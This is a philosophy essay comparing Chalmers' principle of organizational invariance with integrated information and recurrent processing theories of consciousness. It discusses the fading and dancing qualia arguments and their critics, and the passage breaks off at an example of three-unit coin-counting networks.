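# Organizational invariance and causal-structure theories of consciousness: functionalism at a finer grain?

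## Functional organization, causal structure and grain

Functionalism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind on which mental states depend on how a system works, specifically on how its inputs affect its internal states and how those states affect one another and its behaviour. On these views, what the system is made of does not matter in itself. If functionalism is true, something other than a living brain could have experiences, meaning that there would be something it is like to be that thing. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers stated one of the more exact versions, the principle of organizational invariance. It holds that two systems whose parts interact in the same way, at a fine enough level of detail, have the same experiences, whether the parts are neurons or silicon chips.

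Other theories also tie consciousness to how a system's parts act on one another. The best developed is integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, and some readings of recurrent processing theory make the same link. These theories and functionalism seem to require much the same thing for consciousness, a certain pattern of cause and effect. People usually present them as rivals of functionalism because their defenders deny that the right behaviour or program is enough for consciousness. Whether the requirements really are the same depends on a few definitions, above all on what counts as a part.

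### Parts, states and rules

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, asks which physical properties give rise to experience. Some people have suggested biochemical properties and others quantum-mechanical ones, but his own candidate is the brain's functional organization. A functional organization consists only of a number of parts, a number of possible states for each part, and rules for how each part's next state depends on the present states of all the parts and on outside inputs, plus rules for any outputs. A physical system realizes the organization if it divides into the right number of physical parts, each with the right number of states, and the causes and effects among them follow the rules.

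A small system shows how this works. It has two switches, A and B, each either up or down, and a clock. At every tick, A moves to B's previous position, and B moves to the opposite of A's previous position. A lamp is lit whenever A is up. If both switches start down, only B is up after one tick, both are up after two, only A is up after three, and both are down again after four. The lamp is therefore dark for two ticks and then lit for two.

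That description has two parts with two states each. A coarser description has a single part with four states, W, X, Y and Z, each of which leads to the next, and a lamp that lights in Y and Z. Both descriptions are true of the switches. A four-position dial that a motor turns one notch per tick also fits the coarser description, but not the finer one. If you jam switch B, A comes to rest too, but nothing you can do to the dial corresponds to jamming B alone.

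Someone could still relabel the dial so that it follows the rules for the switches, by counting "A is up" as true when the dial points to its third or fourth position and "B is up" as true when it points to its second or third. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, replies that it is natural to require each part in the description to correspond to a distinct physical region of the system, though he adds that there may be alternatives. This requirement matters a good deal for computers, where one physical region can stand in for many parts.

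The grain of a description is how finely it divides a system, including how finely it divides time. If switches A and B are observed only at every second tick, each is always in the opposite state from the previous observation. At this grain, each switch simply reverses itself independently of the other, even though the two interact from one tick to the next.

Chalmers also calls what the finer descriptions capture a system's causal topology, meaning the pattern of interaction among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the causal links work. Moving or stretching the system, replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, or replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one leaves the causal topology unchanged. Chalmers calls a property that survives all such changes an organizational invariant. Most properties are not organizational invariants. An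 aeroplane on the ground can keep its causal topology, but it is no longer flying, and a gut whose parts have all been replaced by pieces of metal no longer digests anything. Chalmers claims that experience, unlike flying and digestion, is an organizational invariant.

### The principle and its grain clause

According to the principle of organizational invariance, if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain has qualitatively identical experiences. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since, as Chalmers points out, his sleeping twin would share his organization but not his experiences. Two systems that meet both conditions are functional isomorphs.

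The grain must be fine enough to fix the system's behavioural dispositions, that is, what it would do in any circumstance. Describing a brain as two interdependent hemispheres, for example, would not tell you how its owner will answer a question. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough and that a coarser level might be. The principle therefore does not require a copy of every molecule.

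However, the clause also admits coarse descriptions. In the toy system, the description with one part and four states already determines everything the lamp will do, so it satisfies the clause, and the dial counts as an isomorph of the two switches. The same problem arises for larger systems because, as Chalmers notes, any finite description with many parts has a single-part counterpart with the same inputs and outputs. He keeps the principle from becoming a claim about behaviour by insisting elsewhere on descriptions with many separate parts. He prefers these because they capture causal organization at a much finer grain and are far harder for a physical system to satisfy. A claim that two systems share their organization is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the grain.

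The principle implies that if a system is conscious, so are its isomorphs, but it does not settle which organizations are conscious in the first place. The two switches might therefore have no experience at all. The principle also leaves open whether systems organized differently from a brain have experiences.

Organizational invariance is also a claim about the laws of nature. Chalmers supports it with thought experiments in which chips replace neurons a few at a time, which he offers as plausibility arguments, not proofs. He grants that a system with a person's organization but no experience is conceivable, and perhaps even logically possible. But he claims that our world contains no such system, because organization brings experience with it by natural necessity, as mass brings gravity. He calls this position nonreductive functionalism. Because it does not identify experience with organization,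 many physicalists can accept it, and so can property dualists, who take experience to be something over and above the physical facts. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, which classifies objections to conscious machines, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) likewise observe that even if dualism is true, the right organization could still suffice for consciousness as a matter of psychophysical law.

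### Behaviour, programs and organization

"Functionalism" covers several claims that differ in how much two systems must share. The least demanding is input–output functionalism, on which only the mapping from inputs to outputs matters. Michael Pelczar defends a version of it in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, using a well-known case that goes back to Ned Block. A computer replaces someone's brain and exchanges radio signals with the nerves of the body. Its program is an enormous workbook of spreadsheets. At each moment the computer finds the body's current sensory state in the first column, sends the motor signal listed in the second, and opens the sheet named in the third. The entries make the body behave exactly as it would have with its original brain. An input–output functionalist concludes that this system has the person's mind. On the more common view, which Pelczar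 calls mainstream functionalism, the detailed neuron-level processing between the senses and the muscles also matters, so the workbook may have no mind at all. Pelczar counts Chalmers as a mainstream functionalist.

Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation suffices for consciousness, on any hardware. Campero and colleagues note that "running the right computation" can mean computing the right function or computing it by the right method, a distinction they illustrate with two sorting procedures that put the same list in order by different steps. On the first reading, the view is hard to distinguish from input–output functionalism. People who work on machine consciousness mostly mean the second, which is also the sense used here.

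A functionalist can consistently deny that any digital computer could be conscious. In *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes bare functionalism, the view that causal relations to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states determine which mental state a system is in, from the stronger claim that computational structure is enough. Someone who holds only the bare view can require a mind to have concrete effects, such as actually screaming when in pain, or hold that some of the causal relations that matter are not computations. The claim that the computation can be digital is stronger still.

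Chalmers nevertheless gets from organization to computation in two steps. First, he holds that a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. This must hold for every transition in the program, including those that never occur. A wall whose molecules happen to pass through a suitable series of states one afternoon does not implement the program, because it would not have gone through the right states from a different start. For a computation with a thousand parts and ten possible values for each, there are at least 10<sup>1000</sup> such conditions, and almost no physical system meets them by chance. Second, he argues that any system's causal topology can be written as a computation of this many-part kind, provided that each part has only finitely many states that affect the others. Every implementation of that computation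 then has the same topology and, by the invariance principle, the same experience.

If both steps hold, invariance of fine-grained organization and computational functionalism are either both true or both false. The weak point is the word "implements", because programmers do not ordinarily require each variable in a program to have its own piece of hardware that acts directly on the others. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, explains the difficulty in terms of levels of description. An algorithm is a more abstract description than the causal structure of the machine that runs it, so many different causal structures can run the same algorithm, and the description omits the differences between them. One can therefore accept the invariance principle and reject computational functionalism, on the ground that the machine running the program does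 not share the brain's organization at the grain that matters for consciousness. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, try to narrow the gap from the functionalist side by identifying the organization relevant to consciousness with a minimal structure that belongs to the system itself, rather than with an arbitrary input–output mapping or a computational description that an observer imposes.

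### Material and wiring

Arguments about machine consciousness often depend on whether "the physical substrate matters", a phrase people use for two different ideas. One is the material, such as carbon or silicon, neurotransmitters or voltages. The other is the wiring, meaning the actual physical units of a system and the causal links between them. If every copper link in a machine is replaced with optical fibre and the pattern of connections is kept, the material changes but the wiring doesn't. If two switches are replaced with a single processor that stores both positions in memory and computes the new ones in turn, the wiring changes, even if every component is still silicon. Whether the causal topology also changes is disputable, because that depends on which parts and time steps a description may use.

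When defenders of integrated information theory say that consciousness depends on the physical substrate, they mean that it depends on how the substrate's components are causally connected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* describes the theory as requiring "physical, not merely functional, integration", which a reader could mistakenly take to mean that brains have some special ingredient. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) defines a substrate as a set of units that one can observe and manipulate, and all its later calculations use the probabilities with which states of those units lead to other states. *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) adds that there is no need for intrinsic properties such as mass and charge. *From cacophony to hierarchy* likewise presents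 the theory as one in which the material does not matter in itself, but the causal grain at which the components interact does.

### Integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory

Chalmers starts from systems and asks which of them share an experience, whereas Tononi starts from experience, asks what every experience must be like, and looks for physical systems with matching properties. The basic physical notion is cause–effect power, the degree to which a system's present state constrains its own past and future states. You measure it by putting the system into each of its possible states, by force if necessary, and recording which states follow and with what probability. If both switches are up now, then a moment ago A was down and B was up, and in a moment A will be up and B will be down. The pair's present state therefore constrains its past and future, and it does so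 for the pair itself, whether or not anyone looks at the lamp.

The theory next tests whether the system is irreducible. It divides the system in two, removes the influence of one part on the other, and measures how much cause–effect power is lost. If some cut loses nothing, there are two separate systems rather than one. A digital camera is the standard illustration. Its sensor contains many light-detecting elements that do not affect one another, so the picture is informative to a viewer but the sensor as a whole integrates no information. The two switches are integrated when described from one tick to the next, because cutting the link from A to B, or the link from B to A, makes one switch's next position unpredictable. When the description skips every second tick, the same cut loses nothing. System integrated information, written φ<sub>s</sub>, measures what is lost at the cut that makes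 the least difference.

In any sizeable network, many overlapping sets of units will be irreducible to some degree. A complex is a set whose φ<sub>s</sub> is higher than that of every set that overlaps it, and only complexes are conscious. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a network of three units, a, B and C. The φ<sub>s</sub> of a and B together is 0.17, that of all three units is 0.13, and that of a alone is 0.06. The pair is therefore the complex, and C is part of its surroundings, although it is connected to the pair. This rule, called exclusion, has no counterpart in Chalmers' principle, under which the same stretch of matter can realize many organizations at once without one ruling out the others.

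Exclusion also applies across grains. The units of a complex may be groups of smaller units, and its time steps may span many smaller steps. Tononi and Boly mention proteins, ion channels, synapses, neurons and tightly connected groups of neurons as levels at which a scientist might usefully describe a brain. In integrated information theory, only the grain at which the complex's φ<sub>s</sub> is highest is the grain of consciousness, and the others contribute nothing to how the experience feels. The system's causal powers fix this grain, and behaviour plays no part. For Chalmers, by contrast, any grain that fixes behaviour is good enough, and there may be several.

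Being a complex makes a system conscious, and a further structure accounts for what its experience is like. When a subset of units in the complex has an irreducible cause and effect of its own, *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) calls that cause and effect a causal distinction. It calls the overlaps among distinctions causal relations. All the distinctions and relations together make up the Φ-structure, and the sum of their φ values, Φ, measures how much consciousness there is. By Tononi and Boly's upper bounds, a complex of two on–off units can specify at most three distinctions and seven relations. For ten units, the limit is 1,023 distinctions, and the limit on relations is a number with 308 digits. This growth makes it infeasible to compute a brain's Φ-structure by listing its distinctions and relations.

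The central claim of integrated information theory is that an experience is identical to its Φ-structure. This is a stronger connection than the law of nature Chalmers proposes, which leaves open what experience is. The claim also leads Tononi and Boly to conclude that present-day computers could become functionally equivalent to us without being phenomenally equivalent, which sounds like a flat rejection of functionalism. How far this conflicts with organizational invariance depends on what "functionally equivalent" means. If it means having the same inputs and outputs, Chalmers also does not claim that functionally equivalent systems must have the same experience.

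Recurrent processing theory, which began with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, holds that consciousness arises when activity in a network feeds back, so that later stages of processing act on earlier ones instead of only passing signals forward. The theory is usually applied to the visual system, and it has no measure like Φ. The feedback it requires could be algorithmic, meaning a loop in the computation in which the result of one step returns as input to an earlier stage, or physical, meaning a loop among physical parts that act on one another. *From cacophony to hierarchy* distinguishes these readings and places the physical one at the same level as integrated information theory. The name "recurrent processing theory" doesn't determine which reading the theory's supporters should prefer. Global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information throughout a system,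 allows the same two readings.

A real or imagined system can match a brain in its behaviour, its program, its causal topology at some grain, its wiring or its material, and theories differ over which of these matters for consciousness. For each case, we can ask whether sharing organization at a stated grain guarantees sharing experience, and whether running the right program does.

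## A brain rebuilt neuron by neuron in silicon

Imagine a copy of a person's brain in which a silicon chip does the job of each neuron, and the chips are connected as the neurons were. If each neuron counts as one part, the copy is a functional isomorph of the original. It shares the brain's behaviour and its causal topology at that grain, but not its material. People's intuitions differ about whether the copy would be conscious. Chalmers does not think intuition can settle the matter, since it seems just as odd that 10<sup>11</sup> brain cells should produce experience as that silicon chips should, and yet brain cells do. He instead offers two thought experiments. In each, he supposes that organizational invariance is false and derives a consequence he thinks we have good reason to reject.

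Invariance could fail in two ways. The copy might have no experience at all, which philosophers call absent qualia ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Or it might have different experiences from the original, such as experiencing blue where the original experiences red, which they call inverted qualia.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers supposes that Dave is conscious and that Robot, his silicon copy, experiences nothing. He then imagines a long series of systems leading from Dave to Robot. In the earliest, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal, the chip computes on it, and the result goes back out in electrical and chemical form. Later, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and signal each other digitally, so they need no transducers between them. Chips replace more and more neurons until no biochemical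 process is essential. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to contribute something, chips replace them as well.

The premise is that a chip with the right input–output function leaves the brain's functional organization unchanged. If so, every system in the series is an isomorph of Dave and would do and say whatever he would.

If Dave is conscious and Robot is not, experience must disappear somewhere along the way. It might vanish all at once, when a chip replaces some particular neuron. You could then make a whole field of experience blink on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers rejects this because it would require an abrupt discontinuity in the laws of nature, unlike any we know of, and because any point for the break would be arbitrary. He argues that nonlinear systems, in which a small change can have a large effect, are no precedent,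 because the affected quantity still passes through intermediate values.

Otherwise experience must fade. Suppose Joe is about halfway along the series. Dave is at a basketball game, where he sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears fans shouting and has a throbbing headache. Joe, in the same seat, might see tepid pink and murky brown, hear a distant rumble and feel a mild twinge. Yet Joe exclaims about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, just as Dave does. If judging is a matter of how a system functions, Joe also judges that the uniforms look bright. He would then be a sane, attentive, conscious being who is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing and cannot find out. Chalmers thinks this very implausible, because in every familiar case, conscious beings who are not distracted or irrational can judge their own experience fairly well.

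If experience neither vanishes nor fades, Robot has it too. The conclusion is that absent qualia do not occur in our world. The argument doesn't show that Robot's experiences are like Dave's. If red shifted gradually towards blue along the series, the systems in the middle would still have vivid experiences and experience the distinctions they report, so none of them would be in Joe's position.

Chalmers allows that each replacement might remove a little experience, and objects to what experience would then be like partway through the series. Some people instead read his argument as an induction, which is a form of reasoning that can also "prove" that a single grain of sand is a heap. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it this way, with the premise that replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so experience stays the same, and so on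 to the last neuron.

The philosopher John Searle describes the middle of the replacement differently. His patient realizes he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the processing corresponds to this horrified belief, because the remaining neurons and the system as a whole behave as they did before. He also discusses people with blindness denial, who believe they can see when they probably have no visual experience. They are as badly mistaken as Joe, but Chalmers points out that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as Dave's.

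### Dancing qualia

Now suppose that Dave sees red and his silicon isomorph sees blue. Chalmers looks at the systems in the series in which chips have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable steps cannot lead from red to blue, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their makeup. Let these two systems be Dave and Bill. Bill has a silicon circuit where Dave has a neural one.

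The thought experiment then adds a copy of Bill's silicon circuit to Dave's head as a backup, with a switch that determines which circuit drives the rest of the brain. When the neural circuit is active, Dave looks at an apple and sees red. When the silicon circuit is active, he is physically just like Bill, apart from an idle neural circuit, so he sees blue. If the switch is flipped repeatedly, his experience alternates between red and blue. But his functional organization is the same in both positions, so he shows no surprise and doesn't judge that anything has changed.

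Chalmers assumes that an idle circuit makes no difference to experience, that Dave remains the same subject when the switch flips, and that a rational person who is paying attention would notice a large change in experience. If these premises hold, functional isomorphs cannot have noticeably different experiences, which rules out all but very mild inversion. The same set-up works against absent qualia, since the switch could also alternate vivid experience with faint experience.

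Limiting the replacement to one-tenth of the brain supports the premise that the subject remains the same person. If the switch replaced half the brain, someone could reasonably say that it created a new person, who would have no change to notice. Chalmers accepts that the argument does not exclude a slight inversion between two barely different shades of red, or an inversion at the unattended edge of the visual field. It also does not directly cover the idea that experience depends on a person's distant past, or isomorphs that run much faster or slower than a brain, because their circuits would not work in Dave's head. He regards all of these as possible but unmotivated.

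He also points out that neurons constantly change at the molecular level while continuing to do the same job. If such details could alter experience, our own qualia might be changing all the time without our noticing. Our only reason to think they aren't is the principle that we notice large changes in our experience.

In principle, someone could carry out the switching experiment. Chalmers predicts that the subject would report a constant red, and says that this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. That seems to overstate the evidence. The two circuits have the same effects on the rest of the brain, so the subject would report a constant red whether or not the colours danced. The report is evidence of constant experience only if we already accept that the subject would notice a dancing colour.

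In 1995, Chalmers thought the dancing argument was much the stronger of the two, but he later reversed this ranking. In *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, the philosopher Miguel Ángel Sebastián reports that research on change blindness, in which people miss large changes in what they are looking at, led Chalmers to concede that the dancing argument falls short of a reductio. The massive switching in Dave's brain might explain his errors, which are momentary, whereas Joe's errors persist.

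### How well people know their own experience

Both arguments depend on our being good judges of our current experience, and Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that we are. Some people say that at any moment they experience a wide, detailed visual field, along with sounds and the feel of their feet in their shoes. Others say they experience only the one or few things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel thinks the two groups really disagree, rather than having radically different experiences, so at least one must be badly wrong about its own experience. Checking whether you can feel your feet may produce the feeling, so the mistake may be like thinking the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever you look. If ordinary people can be this wrong, Joe's mistake is less absurd than it seems at first.

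Schwitzgebel also thinks the setup of the dancing case makes the change in experience hard to notice. Suppose, as a crude model, that a module near the front of the brain introspects using signals from the visual cortex at the back. The switch changes the experience but leaves those signals as they were. We should then expect introspection not to detect the change, just as we should expect a brain in a vat to be fooled if its sensory signals continued as normal.

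A defender of Chalmers can reply that ordinary mistakes are correctable. As Sebastián emphasizes, someone who misses a change in a picture will usually see it after attending to the right spot, whereas Dave will never notice the colours dancing, however closely he attends. This difference makes the dancing case stranger than change blindness, but it comes from the design of the switch, so it does not show that such a case could not occur.

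*The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) calls the dancing argument an argument by assumption. A computer model of the planets can share the causal organization of the real planets although nothing in the model moves. Feeling may be like motion in this way, except that only the one who feels can observe it. Invariance would then be false, and Chalmers grants that this is conceivable. The analogy fits less well when the silicon part sits in a living head and exchanges real signals with neurons. It also doesn't explain how Dave could observe the difference if observing it would change what he thinks and says.

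Ned Block questions whether Joe is unimpaired, objecting that the processes Joe uses to introspect are misfiring (reported in Mogensen 2025, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*). Chalmers calls Joe healthy because he functions exactly as Dave does, but this assumes that health depends only on functional organization, which an opponent of invariance has no reason to grant. Mogensen finds the objection understandable but would not be surprised if Chalmers's argument could be repaired, since Joe's situation is bizarre whether or not we call it a pathology. He also thinks Chalmers needs to explain why Joe's unnoticed deficit is so much harder to accept than actual cases of blindness denial.

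### Change of experience and experience of change

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, accept that it would be implausible for someone to experience dancing colours and report nothing. They deny that Chalmers' switch produces such a person. They call the subject Bob and give each configuration its own name. CarboBob is Bob's body and brain with the neural visual cortex connected, and SiliBob is the same body and brain with the silicon cortex connected. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, so flipping the switch changes the experience. It doesn't follow that either system has an experience of change, and they accuse Chalmers of sliding from one claim to the other.

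They then argue that neither system would experience a change. To notice one, SiliBob would have to compare the present blue with a remembered red, but the brain does not store experiences as such. On their account, remembering a colour means reactivating some of the machinery in the visual cortex that was used to see it. When SiliBob recalls how the apple looked a moment ago, the recall happens in the silicon cortex, so the remembered apple is blue too. They also imagine a switch that instantly destroys the whole brain and replaces it with a copy in the other material. The new silicon brain would be physically the same even if no neural brain had preceded it, so it could hardly notice a difference from its predecessor.

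Chalmers' limit of one-tenth was meant to stop critics from saying that the switch creates a new person. It does not fully answer van Heuveln and colleagues, who set aside how many people there are and ask only whether the newly connected system experiences a change. Another reply is that their account only moves the error, because SiliBob now misremembers what Bob saw a second ago. The account also depends on which parts of the brain memory uses. If recalling red relied on parts outside the switched circuit, SiliBob could remember red, see blue, and still judge that nothing had changed, which Chalmers finds incredible.

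Still, the criticism exposes a weakness. Chalmers says that Dave will not notice because his organization is the same in both positions. Van Heuveln and colleagues agree that he will not notice, and explain why this might be unsurprising. They do not claim that invariance is false. Their objection also doesn't apply to the fading argument, because Joe's mistake is about his present experience and doesn't depend on memory. This is another reason to think the fading argument is the stronger of the two.

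### Vague boundaries

Mogensen accepts Chalmers' premise about introspection but still tries to escape the fading argument. He considers a biological theory on which a particular experience is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity spread across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of brain activity. Mogensen thinks there is presumably no exact percentage of silicon at which something stops being a brain. Similarly, if someone gradually replaced the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, it would remain a statue of Aristotle, but at some stage it would be unclear whether it was still bronze.

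On this view, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and definite that he has no other, such as tepid pink. No system in the series is definitely conscious and wrong about its experience, and there is no step at which we can truly say that experience was present before and absent after. Joe may insist that he is definitely conscious when he isn't, but anyone who denies invariance already accepts that Robot will do the same. Chalmers' evidence about introspection comes from people who are definitely conscious, so it does not show how a borderline case would judge itself.

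The obvious objection is that consciousness has no borderline cases, so either there is something it is like to be Joe or there isn't. Chalmers and many other philosophers share this intuition. Mogensen replies that life evolved from single cells to humans by small steps, so a sharp boundary between unconscious and conscious animals seems incredible. He adds that what counts as brain activity is plainly vague, so insisting that consciousness has no borderline cases begs the question against a biological theory.

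Some philosophers, however, believe that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot know. If they are right, some single replacement extinguishes Dave's experience. To make this less mysterious, Mogensen imagines writing a sentence about a pair of bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly with the pencil each time. The writing gets fainter until at some point no sentence is left, but the socks it describes never become less yellow. Likewise, the physical vehicle of an experience could degrade while the experience represented bright uniforms to the very end.

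Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez have defended sudden disappearance in another way, which Mogensen also examines. They let a number H measure how vivid an experience is, and suppose that it changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H<sup>3</sup> − H<sup>5</sup>,

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the values at which H can rest. One is H = 0. The others satisfy H<sup>2</sup> = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2, which has real solutions only when L is at least −1/4. At that threshold H is about 0.71, and the slightest further decrease in L leaves zero as the only resting value, so the experience goes out. The mathematics shows that a tiny cause could end a vivid experience. Mogensen replies that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that H still passes through every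 value between 0.71 and zero as it falls. During that fall, however quick, the subject would have a fading experience and report a full one.

Mogensen's own defence is harder to sustain if the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons before touching any others. The rest of Joe's brain is still neural, so it seems that he should keep his headache and the noise of the crowd but lose his sight without noticing. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by assuming what he calls neural holism, on which the activity behind the headache is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern. Since Joe's brain-wide pattern is now part silicon, it is indeterminate whether any of his original experience remains, including the headache. This does not apply to someone blind from damage to the visual cortex, whose remaining pattern is wholly neural and does not include vision.

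Holism is controversial, but Chalmers has endorsed a version of it for experience, with some caveats. A critic could reject it by appealing to Lamme's recurrent processing theory, on which local feedback in the visual areas can produce visual experience by itself. But such local activity need not be available for report, so the theory gives reason to doubt that people can always judge their own experience accurately. Mogensen concludes that the fading argument faces a problem whether its defender accepts holism or rejects it on these grounds, though he allows that there may be reasons to reject holism that don't cast doubt on introspection.

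The defence is convincing for theories that make neural or biological material part of what consciousness is. It helps causal structure theorists much less, because they deny that the material matters in itself. Integrated information theory, for instance, assigns every set of units a definite φ<sub>s</sub> at a given grain, so its defenders cannot appeal to the vagueness of the word "brain".

### Invariance and panpsychism

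Panpsychism is the view that mind is a basic feature of the physical world. In *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, Sebastián considers a weaker version, on which the fundamental physical entities have an inner nature that gives rise to consciousness when they are suitably arranged. Physics describes only what these entities do, not their inner nature. Chalmers has shown sympathy for both panpsychism and organizational invariance, but Sebastián argues that nobody has good reason to hold both.

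Sebastián's first argument starts from the fact that very different things could do a neuron's job, such as a circuit of vacuum tubes, a circuit of transistors, or perhaps even a person, and that these contain different numbers of fundamental entities in different arrangements. If replacing neurons with them changes or removes experience, invariance is false. If experience always stays the same, the inner nature of the entities seems to contribute nothing to it. A panpsychist could answer that inner nature determines whether there is experience at all and organization determines which experience it is. Sebastián thinks this gives up the main motive for panpsychism, because one could then conceive of a physical duplicate of our world, made of the same entities, in which people have different experiences. Panpsychists adopted their view to block conceivability arguments of this kind.

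The second argument also uses the switch, but in an imagined world that obeys our physics and contains two sorts of fundamental entity, only one of which can give rise to experience. Marta lives in this world and has a terrible headache. Surgeons give her a backup for the relevant circuit, physically identical but built from the other sort of entity. Flipping the switch makes her pain come and go, but she can't tell. If panpsychism is true, Sebastián says, no observation could rule out that we live in a world like Marta's, so panpsychists lose their reason for thinking that qualia never fade or dance in our world.

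One reply is to deny that Marta's world is possible and claim that only entities with our kind of inner nature could obey our physics. Sebastián accepts that this is coherent, but it is a much stronger commitment than panpsychists otherwise need. A more promising reply is that Chalmers claimed only to say what is plausible in our world. The hypothesis that a world contains two physically indistinguishable kinds of entity is more complicated than the hypothesis that it contains one, so a panpsychist can assign it a low probability. Sebastián's principle of evidence is too strict. On this principle, an observation supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis holds in every relevant world where the observation does, and he counts every world with our physics as relevant. Ordinary evidence about the unobserved rarely meets that standard. In any case, a causal structure theorist who attaches no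 importance to inner nature can ignore the objection.

### What is inside the chip

Chalmers needs each chip to have the same input–output function as the neuron it replaces. A neuron's response depends on its history, so the chip must match it over sequences of inputs, not just single ones, and must also reproduce every way in which the neuron affects its surroundings. If it does, the rest of the brain carries on as before. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which describes tiny robots that map a neuron and then take over its work, explicitly assumes that replacing a neuron preserves the behaviour of both the component and the whole system.

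But this does not settle what happens inside the component. Suppose the two switches from earlier are one component of a larger machine, and the rest of the machine responds only to their lamp. You could replace them with the four-position dial without changing how the rest of the machine behaves. Whether the machine has kept its organization depends on whether the switches counted as one part or as two interacting parts.

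Neurons also have parts that act on one another, such as ion channels and synapses. A chip could reproduce a neuron's responses by computing them from a stored table or a mathematical model, without having any part that corresponds to a particular channel. A causal structure theorist can therefore deny that the series from Dave to Robot keeps all the relevant organization fixed. If experience depends on causal interactions at a finer grain than the neuron, or on the chip's internal wiring, matching the neuron's local function doesn't guarantee the same experience.

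This objection is fair, but it does not defeat the fading argument, because Chalmers doesn't assume that neuron-level organization is enough for experience. He infers it from Joe's case. If the chips' insides make Joe's experience fade, he still talks and reasons like Dave, and he is still badly wrong about his own experience. Someone who says the inside matters therefore has to accept that a rational being can be this wrong, or find a fault elsewhere in the argument. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* takes Tononi and his collaborator Christof Koch to be committed to gradual fading. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) treats the fading and dancing cases as a problem for integrated information theory, because the theory allows experience to separate from cognition in a way Chalmers thinks we should reject.

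The theorist could instead say that Joe's beliefs have changed along with his experience. Chalmers' reply to Searle is weaker here, since the chips differ physically inside from the neurons they replaced, and that difference might correspond to a difference in belief. But the new beliefs would have no effect on anything outside the chips. Joe's remaining neurons would still lead him to praise the bright uniforms, and it is hard to see why computing a neuron's output in a different way should amount to thinking that the uniforms look dull.

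If the chips also copied the neuron's internal causal structure, a causal structure theorist would have no reason to expect silicon alone to change consciousness. The disagreement is over the grain at which invariance holds. Chalmers thinks a grain fine enough to fix behaviour is sufficient, whereas the causal structure theorist may require a finer one.

Chalmers' own argument, however, seems to need more than sameness of behaviour. Suppose instead that one device replaces a growing group of neurons. It has no separate part for each neuron, only a table listing the group's joint response to every possible history of inputs. Behaviour never changes, and eventually a single table controls the body, much like the workbook of spreadsheets in Pelczar's case. If sameness of behaviour were enough for the fading argument to work, the argument would show that the table is conscious, which is what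 an input–output functionalist believes and what Chalmers' many-part conception of organization is supposed to avoid. The natural answer is that the table destroys the internal processing that made up Dave's judgements, so the intermediate systems are no longer rational believers who are mistaken about their experience. Chalmers has given a similar answer to Mark Bishop, who imagined gradually turning a system into one that can only run through a single fixed series of states. The parts replaced at each step must therefore be small enough to preserve thinking as well as behaviour. Neurons probably are, but the argument does not establish how much larger the parts could be.

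Chalmers extends the reasoning beyond chips to a case in which tiny people replace the neurons one at a time. The people then double up, each doing several neurons' work and keeping written records of the neurons' states, until a single person does everything. He holds that this system would also have experiences, provided the causal organization survived, even if only among marks on paper. That condition is much harder to meet here, because two chips joined by a wire act on each other directly, while two marks on paper affect each other only when the person reads one and rewrites the other.

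The same difficulty arises for computers. Aides' *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia* treats Chalmers' thought experiments as part of a case for conscious computers, and more generally for the claim that the right kind of computation has a mind. If the thought experiments succeed, they show that a physical system has the same experiences as a particular brain if it has a part for each neuron, each part does that neuron's local job, and the parts affect one another as the neurons did. This would be true even if Rosa Cao is right that no chip could do a neuron's whole job, because the principle only concerns what such a system would experience if it existed. A conventional processor can calculate what every neuron in a brain will do next without having a physical part for each one. To conclude that the processor is conscious, we would also need to show that its stored values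 count as parts that act on one another, which neither the fading nor the dancing argument addresses.

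## Networks that behave alike but are wired differently

Dave's silicon copy has a part for every neuron and the same connections between the parts. You can also change only how a system's parts act on one another, while keeping its behaviour, its number of parts and even the sequence of its overall states. The consequences for organizational invariance and integrated information theory are easiest to see in very small networks, because you can list all their possible states.

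### Three ways to count eight coins

Albantakis and colleagues describe three networks, any of which could run a tollbooth whose gate opens once for every eight valid coins. Each network has three units that are either on (1) or off (0), so it has eight possible states, numbered 0 to 7. Each coin moves the network to the next state, or from state 7 back to state 0. Without a coin, the network stays in its current state.

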